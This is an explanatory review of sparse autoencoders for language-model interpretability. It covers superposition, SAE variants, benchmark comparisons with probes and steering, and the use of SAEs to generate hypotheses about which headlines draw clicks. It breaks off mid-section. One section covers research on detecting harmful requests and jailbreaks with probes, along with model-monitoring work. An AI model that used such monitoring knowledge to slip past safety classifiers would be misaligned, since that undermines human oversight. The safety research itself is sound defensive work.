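# Sparse autoencoders as tools for discovering features and studying the geometry of language model representations

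## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a long list of numbers that the language model computes while processing text and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Many of these items match something a person can describe, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

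Interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rose steeply after 2023, but opinion then split. Two large comparisons in 2025 found that simpler methods did better on concepts the researchers had named in advance, both at detecting a concept in a text and at steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations (internal numbers). In response, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its SAE research. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these results don't undermine the best use of SAEs, which is finding concepts nobody had thought to name. Whether they are right depends largely on what an SAE does to the activations it receives.

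### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each layer combines attention, which moves information between tokens, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of units called neurons. Both parts read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their output back to it, so the vector accumulates the outputs of all earlier layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

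Activations are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An older vision model has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

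The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that these directions add together. Under this hypothesis, if a text has two properties with directions d₁ and d₂ and strengths a₁ and a₂, its activation is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. A well-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only the representation has to be linear, not the computation that produces it. Whether a text is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of its words, but the model can still represent the result along a single direction.

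A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a model uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Each active feature then also looks like a faint trace of many others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together.

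Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would make this trade by training toy networks to compress 20 synthetic features into 5 numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were present all the time, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them by using directions that were not all perpendicular, at first in opposite pairs. This happened only with a ReLU at the output, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so filters out small amounts of interference. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far the toy results carry over to real models.

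Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition, so that the neurons could be read directly, but found that neurons stay polysemantic even when only one can fire at a time. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a single on-off neuron must help predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires only for the first token, but ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for the first two, so training favours the mixed neuron. The remaining option was to take the trained model as it is and look for the directions afterwards.

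### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE does this with two maps. For an activation x of n numbers and a dictionary of m features, where m is usually much larger than n, they are:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The encoder matrix E and the offsets b and c produce f, a list of m numbers that holds the activation value of each feature. Most are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector which that feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large sample of activations:

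L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared error term favors accurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty grows with the total feature activation and so pushes most features to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the squared error. Without some pressure toward sparsity, a dictionary with more directions than the activation has dimensions could reproduce the activation in infinitely many ways, none of them informative. The columns of D have a fixed length of one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the directions very long. Training uses no labels or predefined list of concepts.

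A case in two dimensions shows the mechanism. Let three unit directions stand 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, both offsets are zero, and the activation is x = 2d₁ = (2, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1 because the cosine of 120 degrees is −½. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the decoder returns 2d₁, the original activation. The SAE has identified the one active feature even though three features share two dimensions.

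This method depends on sparsity. For x = 2d₁ + d₂, the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so ReLU keeps only the first and the decoder returns 1.5d₁. This reconstruction omits the weaker feature and reduces the stronger one by a quarter. The same kind of problem occurs in real activations, though it is milder because they have thousands of dimensions, where directions can be much closer to perpendicular and so interfere less.

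In their main run, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features on 8 billion activations from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Some of these features were unusable: 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. To measure what the SAE had missed, the researchers replaced the real activations with its reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The reconstruction preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer normally provides, and an SAE with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. The researchers warn against treating these percentages as the share of the layer that people now understand, because each further gain requires more and more features and some features have no clean interpretation.

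The encoder, a single matrix followed by a ReLU, is also deliberately crude. Finding the sparsest exact combination of directions for a given activation is computationally intractable in general, but stronger approximate methods exist. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker method partly because it handles very large data sets, and partly because a stronger one might find features that the language model itself cannot access. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites work showing that a shared encoder can give worse sparse codes than a separate search for each input. A feature's failure to activate is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the activation.

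### TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs

As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks the values of features that should be active. In the example above, if the first feature has the value a, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, this gives 1.9, although the true value is 2. Most later designs are meant to separate choosing which features are active from estimating how strong they are.

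TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the K largest feature values for each activation, setting the others to zero. This fixes L0, the average number of features active on one input, at K. In the two-dimensional example, K = 1 would give feature values of exactly 2, 0 and 0. The drawback is that a comma receives as many features as a dense technical term. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a batch instead. With K = 50 and a batch of 1,000 activations, they keep the 50,000 largest values in the batch, so some tokens get more features than others. After training, there may be no batch to compare against, so they use a fixed threshold estimated from training.

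JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold θ for each feature. A value above θ passes through unchanged and a value below it becomes zero. The loss is then

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ counts the active features and ignores how strong they are, so the penalty no longer shrinks anything. Counting creates a technical difficulty, because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count exactly as it was and gives training no slope to follow. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, get round it with an approximate gradient near the threshold.

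A Matryoshka SAE can use any of these activation rules but changes the reconstruction term. It orders the dictionary and trains nested portions of it (for example, the first 2,000 features, the first 8,000, and then all of them) to reconstruct the activation separately, with a loss that sums their errors. The early features must therefore be broad enough to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. This is meant to remedy feature splitting, where a broad feature breaks into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, and feature absorption, where a broad feature fails to fire on cases that a narrower one now represents. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for their SAEs but still list its effect on splitting as an open question.

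No design is clearly best. McDougall and colleagues say JumpReLU offers a slightly better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but its comparison with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B had mixed results. The settings may matter more than the choice of design. In one experiment the survey cites, on synthetic data with 128 true features, TopK recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 but only 23.4% at K = 50. Nobody knows the right K for a real language model in advance.

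### Putting features into words

Training yields numbered features without names, far too many for people to inspect by hand. Automated interpretation gives the job to a language model. In outline:

1. Run a large collection of texts through the model and the SAE, and record where a feature fires and how strongly.
2. Show a language model some of the passages that activate the feature, often with others that do not, and ask it to describe what the active ones share.
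3. Pick fresh passages and hide the feature's values on them. Give the language model only its description and these passages, and ask it to predict where the feature fires.
4. Compare the predictions with the true values. The degree of agreement is the description's score.

A feature's description has to be tested on new passages, because it can fit the few texts it was based on without capturing the right pattern. Bricken and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, predict activation values for 540 tokens per feature, then measured the rank correlation between the predictions and the true values. McDougall and colleagues used a simpler test, in which the model sorts a shuffled list of passages by whether they activate the feature.

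The choice of passages also matters. Many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning if one reads only the texts that activate them most, so Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of activation strengths. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate their Arabic-script feature. That share is 98% where the feature is strongly active and 25% where it is barely active, so "fires on Arabic script" describes the strong activations well but is a doubtful description of the weak ones.

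One author also rated 162 features and neurons by hand without knowing which were which. The median score for ranges of feature activation was 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable to the team. The median for neurons was 0, meaning he could not even form a guess. The sample was small and had only one rater, but the gap is wide and the automated scores were also higher for features.

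A description with a good score may still fit several unrelated features, so Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for test passages that include near misses, which are texts that resemble the described concept but lack it. A description of what triggers a feature also doesn't establish what the feature does. To test that, Bricken and colleagues held a feature at a high value while the model generated text, and the text matched the feature's description. The SAE had been trained only on activations, not on the model's outputs, so this result is separate evidence that the model uses the feature's direction.

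### From images to open collections

Researchers trained SAEs directly on images before applying them to language models. Coates and Ng did so with an L1 penalty in 2011, and Makhzani and Frey with the TopK rule in 2014. The features included edges, as Peng and colleagues recount. This was sparse coding, which describes each item in a data set using a few elements of a learned dictionary. After Elhage and colleagues made the case for superposition in 2022, two groups independently applied sparse coding to language model activations instead of pixels. Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues both reported features with much clearer meanings than neurons have. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, moved from small research models to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.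 They found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Anthropic used to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer.

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive, and much research relies on collections that others have published. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope in July 2024, with hundreds of SAEs for two sizes of its open model Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), announced in December 2025, covers the entire Gemma 3 family. In its post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team acknowledges that it had by then deprioritized fundamental research on such tools. Alibaba released Qwen-Scope, with SAEs for seven models, in May 2026. In June, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) described a set for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which are trained to follow requests, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They promised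 to release the weights in the following months.

| Collection | Models | Activations covered | SAE type | Features per SAE | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, attention, MLP | TopK | 32K or 128K | He and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU | 16K to 1M | McDougall and colleagues |
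| Qwen-Scope (2026) | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | residual stream | TopK, K = 50 or 100 | 32K to 128K | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and part of 8B | residual stream, attention, MLP (8B: residual stream only) | JumpReLU | 16K or 65K | He and colleagues |

Gemma Scope 2 has a version of each SAE for both the pretrained model and the chat model. Qwen-Scope covers mostly pretrained models, with Qwen3.5-27B as the exception. Individuals have also released narrower suites, such as *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which has an SAE for each of that model's 64 layers. These SAEs were trained only on programming text, so they may well lack features for subjects that rarely come up in it.

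### Three different jobs

One use of an SAE is to detect a concept chosen in advance, such as whether a text mentions dogs. Anyone who can collect labelled examples of the concept can also train a probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the activations. An SAE is at a disadvantage here because it computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain more information than the activation does, and an imperfect reconstruction is a sign that some has been lost. Peng and colleagues offer this as one reason for SAEs' poor results in detection. A fair test of an SAE on this task compares it with a probe that had the same examples.

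If the question is instead which properties of a headline make people click on it, the concept is what the researcher is trying to find. A probe can't be trained until someone proposes a concept, whereas an SAE supplies thousands of candidates that researchers can rank by how well they predict clicks. The concept need not be new to science, because, as Peng and colleagues note, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. With so many candidates, some will predict clicks by chance, so a finding has to hold up on data not used in the search.

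A third task is to describe how a model arranges its representations, and this may not involve prediction. Researchers can examine which decoder directions lie close together, whether related features form groups, or whether the activations for an ordered concept, such as the days of the week, lie along a curve. The SAE's built-in assumption makes this difficult, because its loss favours sums of a few directions, and it will produce a dictionary of straight directions whether or not the model stores the concept that way.

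## Tests on concepts chosen in advance

In early 2025 three groups tested SAEs on concepts they had chosen in advance, and all three found that simpler methods did better. The size of the gap and the likely reasons for it differ considerably between the tests, and some later work suggests that SAEs can do better than simpler methods.

### Detection with labelled examples

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some are simple, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, while others are hard even for people, such as deciding whether a newspaper put a headline on its front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and trained classifiers on the activation at the last token in layer 20. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope for this model and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

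The SAE probe converts the activation into feature values, keeps the k features (16 or 128) whose average values differ most between the positive and negative training examples, and fits a logistic regression to their values. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including ordinary logistic regression, that worked on the raw activation. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

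With several SAEs and many settings to try, one combination would probably beat the baselines on the test data by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best score on separate validation data for each task, and only then recorded its test score. They did this first with only the five standard methods and then with SAE probes added to the pool. If SAEs contribute something new, the average test score should be higher with the SAE probes included.

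With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help little here, because ordinary probes do well with plenty of clean data. They expected SAEs to help more when data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled, so they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score at any setting. The researchers also randomly flipped up to half of the labels. Because noisy validation labels are unreliable for choosing the best method, they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which again did better on average.

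The last difficulty was a difference between the training and test texts. On eight tasks the test set used another language, altered names or harder examples, and SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. The description was accurate for English text but too broad.

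In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single data set when they took each feature's highest value across all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, and SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% when both used only the last token. But the baselines in this comparison still used only the last token. When they added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to weigh most, SAE probes won on only 8.7% of the tasks. Probing scores rose slightly with newer SAE designs, across eight published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

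### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team focused on one practical task, detecting when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training probes on 4,046 prompts and testing them on 3,850 prompts from other data sets. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get round a model's safety training, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

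The SAE probes did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected them to do well there because a probe with a handful of meaningful features has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than one that uses thousands of raw numbers. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 features could, and they also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

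The baseline was so close to perfect that the test could show how far SAEs fell short of it, but not whether they could beat it. The result also comes from a single task. Smith and colleagues say these results alone would not have made them change direction. They gave SAE research lower priority because other groups had also reported failures, because SAEs had known faults such as feature absorption, and because convincing successes were rare. They kept SAEs as one tool among others and still expected them to help with puzzling model behaviour.

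In the discussion of the post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, and doesn't really test SAEs. He said even a perfect SAE could fail such a test. Smith and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, since it depends on the labeler's values, though the linear probe's success would then be surprising. A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that SAEs should still help with tasks people care about, whatever the reason for the failure.

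### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the largest test of steering, a benchmark called *AxBench*, for two sizes of Gemma 2. For each of four model layers, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with automated descriptions. A language model then wrote texts containing each concept. Every method that needed training had 144 labelled examples per concept, half of them positive. The detection test also included near misses, where a related word appeared in a different sense.

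Every concept came from the description of an SAE feature, but this does not necessarily favour SAEs, because Wu and colleagues generated the texts from the descriptions and not from the features' behaviour. If a description is wrong, the test measures how well the feature detects a concept it never tracked.

For steering, they added a multiple of a concept's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

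s = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. This matters because strong steering tends to bring in the concept but make the answer follow the instruction less well. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept using five instructions and measured the result on five others.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
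|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is the simplest of these methods. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average activation on texts with it and uses the result as the direction.

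In detection, the SAE feature with the matching description trailed difference in means by 0.247. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to pick whichever feature best separated the two classes, the gap shrank to 0.025. A suitable feature therefore usually existed, and most of the shortfall came from descriptions that pointed to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE results partly to the limits of automated interpretation. However, a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so much of the task could be solved from vocabulary alone, and scores above 0.9 are weak evidence of how well a method captures a concept.

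Choosing a better feature by this criterion made no difference to steering. The linear probe was also near the top at detection but did worse than SAEs at steering, so not every simple method beat them. Peng and colleagues attribute the success of prompting to developers training chat models to follow instructions. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why difference in means also did better than SAEs. Difference in means and SAE steering both add a direction to the activations, and they differ only in where that direction comes from.

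### Choosing features by what they do

A feature can be a good indicator of a concept without being a good way to produce it, because steering depends on how later layers respond to the feature's direction. Arad and colleagues (2025) addressed this by choosing features by their effect on the model's output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* that Arad and colleagues showed SAE steering works well with features chosen this way.

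Wang and colleagues then tested whether SAEs whose features are easier to describe are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an automated interpretation score and a steering score from the AxBench procedure, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient. This is the share of SAE pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. The coefficient was 0.298. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

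The correlation between interpretation scores and steering was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active features per token. With about 520 it was −0.22, which is not distinguishable from zero with only 15 SAEs at each level. Wang and colleagues then picked features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by an average of 52.5% over the selection method of Arad and colleagues. Among the features that remained, the correlation disappeared. The reported gain may be somewhat too high, because they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. But the correlation was already weak before that step, so a clear description is poor evidence that a feature will steer well.

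Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied to AxBench directly. They suspected that the published descriptions were at fault and replaced them with labels that people had written. Their source was Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". In outline, they matched features to tags as follows:

1. Run the posts through Gemma-2-9B and record how often each feature fires in each post.
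2. For each feature and tag, find the firing rate that best separates posts with the tag from posts without it, and score the match. The score rewards a feature for firing on most posts with the tag and on few others.
3. Discard tags with too few posts, and features that have little direct effect on the output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

On several of the 11 sites, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench and far exceeded the original SAE result. It still fell short of prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen say they also departed from AxBench by tuning the strength separately for each feature, although Wu and colleagues describe doing this for each concept too. Performance fell only modestly when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering features by their effect on the output, so most of the improvement seems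 to come from better matching.

This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well and that AxBench understated how well. But it does not fairly repeat the AxBench test, which started with a concept and then needed a direction for it. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features with the clearest names, so a concept with no good feature never reached the top 50. They describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

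### Where SAE probes came out ahead

The clearest success in detection comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes using probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. For privacy reasons, the team could not train the probes on real messages, so it trained them on synthetic text in English and Japanese and tested them on real messages, which differed in format, length and the mix of personal data.

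SAE probes handled this change better than probes on the raw activations, including ones that learn how much weight to give each token. However, a smaller language model the team fine-tuned for the task found as many items exactly as the SAE probes did, and it did better when partial matches counted. On English data alone, ordinary probes beat SAE probes. Goodfire acknowledges that any probe, not just an SAE probe, is much cheaper than asking a language model to check each message.

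Goodfire offers several possible reasons why its result differs from that of Kantamneni and colleagues. Its task labels each token rather than whole texts, its SAE has a smaller dictionary relative to the model, and the gap between synthetic and real text may be unusually large. Language could also matter, because the SAE was trained on a large amount of unlabelled Japanese text and the ordinary probes were not. Llama 3.1 8B, the model being probed, doesn't officially support Japanese. If this explains the result, SAE probes may do better than ordinary probes wherever unlabelled text from the target domain is plentiful and labelled text is scarce. There isn't enough evidence to establish this, because the result comes from one company's report on one task, and the report shows its main recall results only as charts.

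In a 2025 study of how to monitor language models, Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing of OpenAI found that SAE-based probes beat ordinary ones when little computing power is available at run time. When more is available, they recommend describing the task to the model in a prompt and then probing the resulting activations.

### Does lost information explain the failures?

Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to information lost by the SAE. This loss only means that the best possible classifier on the SAE's features can't beat the best possible classifier on the activation x, and the tests didn't use the best possible classifiers. A linear probe on x can only have a flat boundary, but a linear probe on the features can have a bent one in the space of x, because the encoder applies a ReLU. Suppose x is a single number and a concept is present whenever x is above 1 or below −1.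 No single threshold on x separates these cases from the rest, but the sum of two features, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1), is positive exactly when the concept is present. The features make the task easier for a linear classifier even though they contain less information than x, since both are zero for every x between −1 and 1.

The number of labels matters even more. Forty training texts can be labelled yes or no in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion. A linear probe with thousands of inputs can normally fit all of these labellings, including the meaningless ones. A rule that uses one feature and one threshold, in either direction, can produce at most 80 labellings, which makes at most about 1.3 million across a dictionary of 16,384 features. Such a rule is therefore much less likely to fit the 40 texts by accident. In practice, regularization also limits the linear probe by penalizing large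 weights, but this is still a reason to expect an advantage for SAEs when labels are scarce, provided the dictionary has a feature close to the concept.

Kantamneni and colleagues designed their test to reveal that advantage, but on average it didn't appear even with very few examples. Information loss alone can't explain this, because it only limits what is possible with unlimited labels. Smith and colleagues measured the loss more directly by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This lowered AUC by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts. On unfamiliar ones it lowered AUC by 0.048, or by 0.039 after further training on chat data. The reconstruction therefore drops some information that matters for unfamiliar prompts, but a probe can still achieve most of its original performance without it.

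A poor match between features and concepts probably explains much of the rest. No single feature corresponded well to harmful intent, and the living-room feature covered only the English phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs with more active features made better probes, which is equally consistent with information loss and with concepts being spread over many features. They add that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probes.

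### Finding faults in a data set

Some of the same experiments unintentionally tested discovery as well. Smith and colleagues looked at which features best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation, so they removed this and other accidental differences before running the main test. The clean-up also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison doesn't measure how useful SAEs were in finding the problem. They doubt they would have noticed it with linear probes alone unless they had read through the data.

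Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults and then checked whether they had needed an SAE to find them. One of their tasks was to tell human writing from text by ChatGPT. An SAE feature that fires mainly on full stops did well at this task, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran the ordinary logistic regression for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The regression also responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same fault.

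The other case was CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels looked ungrammatical. Logistic regression also picked out such sentences. To estimate the number of errors, the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the labels. An earlier check with human judges had found 13% disagreement, so some of these contradictions may be the models' mistakes.

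On sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than the larger SAE probe did, and much more often than logistic regression. This is probably because a flexible classifier learns to reproduce errors in its training labels, while a single feature has almost nothing to adjust. But all three had about the same accuracy over the whole set, so the feature must have done worse on sentences with uncontested labels. It is therefore useful for flagging suspect labels, but no better at classifying sentences by grammaticality overall.

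These cases weaken the claim that finding the unexpected requires an SAE, but they don't show that baselines work as well in practice. The researchers noticed both faults through SAE features and only afterwards showed that a baseline could find them. SAE features also come with descriptions that anyone can look up. Kantamneni and colleagues add that, in principle, a linear probe combines everything that helps with the task into one direction, while an SAE separates the clues. If an accidental pattern were only the third most useful clue, it might be hard to see in the texts that activate the probe most.

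### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues sort the evidence by whether a concept is the input or the output of a task. In detection, steering and unlearning (removing a model's knowledge of a subject), the concept is an input, and SAEs have mostly lost to baselines. Their two main examples of success are tasks that output concepts. One is generating hypotheses about what predicts an outcome in a set of texts, and the other is tracing which concepts a model uses while it writes.

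Peng and colleagues proposed this distinction between discovering concepts and working with known ones after the results were in, with the stated aim of reconciling them. There are only two large negative studies and two main positive ones, so other explanations would fit as well, such as the strength of the methods SAEs were compared with. Kantamneni and colleagues repeatedly saw an apparent SAE advantage vanish when they improved the baseline. In the tracing work, as Peng and colleagues describe it, researchers confirmed their findings by intervening on the model but did not compare their method with another. The distinction also has exceptions. Peng and colleagues mention positive results with known concepts, and baselines caught up with SAEs in discovering data-set faults.

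They do, however, have an argument that doesn't depend on past results, which is that errors have different consequences in the two kinds of task. If a feature misses a third of the texts about dogs, a dog detector built on it misses them too. If the same feature suggests that headlines about dogs attract more clicks, researchers can label the headlines for dogs directly and test the idea without the SAE. The feature only has to be good enough to suggest the concept. Direct tests can catch false leads, but they can't reveal concepts for which the SAE has no feature. The argument also gives no reason to think that SAEs suggest better concepts than other methods do. Only comparisons on discovery tasks can show that, and new ones would be a fairer test of the division than the results that inspired it.

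A critic can accept the division and still think SAEs are overrated, because the most important problems may involve known concepts. Developers who want to catch harmful requests already know what they are looking for, and Smith and colleagues expect linear probes, which take little compute, to be useful for this monitoring today. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this view but respond that many important questions in the social sciences, medicine and model auditing start without a known concept.

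Marks rejects the choice between the two. He attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems nobody anticipated. In his view, most of it lies in cases where people know the concept but have no data that isolates it. His example is a classifier trained on biographies that relies on gender as an accidental clue. Someone who has noticed this can read the feature descriptions and switch off the gender features without any text labelled for gender, which a probe would need. Marks concedes that simply deleting gendered words also worked well in this example, which makes it weaker evidence than he first thought. Another commenter doubts that the situation would arise often, since people willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put it into collecting the missing data instead.

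## Finding concepts in text that predict an outcome

HypotheSAEs is a method for finding which concepts in a set of texts predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It is one of the two main successes used to argue that SAEs are best at finding unknown concepts. The same five researchers made that argument in another paper.

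The SAE in this method works on text embeddings, each of which is a single vector that a model computes for a whole text, whereas the activations discussed so far belong to individual tokens. The purpose is also different, because the researchers use the embedding model only as a tool for learning about headlines and their readers.

### A hypothesis about surprise

The website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. Movva and colleagues took 14,128 groups of competing headlines from its archive. They kept the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates in each group, put the two in random order, and tried to predict which had the higher click rate. They used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for validation and 4,400 for a held-out test. Upworthy sometimes reused headlines across experiments, so they made sure that no headline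 appeared in both the training and the held-out pairs.

The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each headline into 1,536 numbers, then trained two small TopK SAEs on the results. One had 256 features with K = 8 and the other had 32 with K = 4, which gave a mix of narrow and broad features. One feature was strongly active on a headline about people who went to rescue a dog and found "A Big Surprise", and on another about a girl who stunned people around the world. It was only weakly active on a headline suggesting that your choice of cable package might be an illusion. Neither SAE was trained on click data, so the feature had not yet been connected to clicks.

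The researchers subtracted the feature values of one headline in each training pair from those of the other, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the winner from these differences. An L1 penalty pushed most of the regression weights to zero, and the researchers adjusted the penalty's strength until exactly 20 of the 288 features remained, including the surprise feature.

GPT-4o then read 10 headlines on which the feature was strongly active and 10 on which it was weakly active, and proposed a property that only the first group had. It did this three times. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each proposal against 200 headlines, and the researchers kept the one that best matched the feature's activity, which was "includes a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared".

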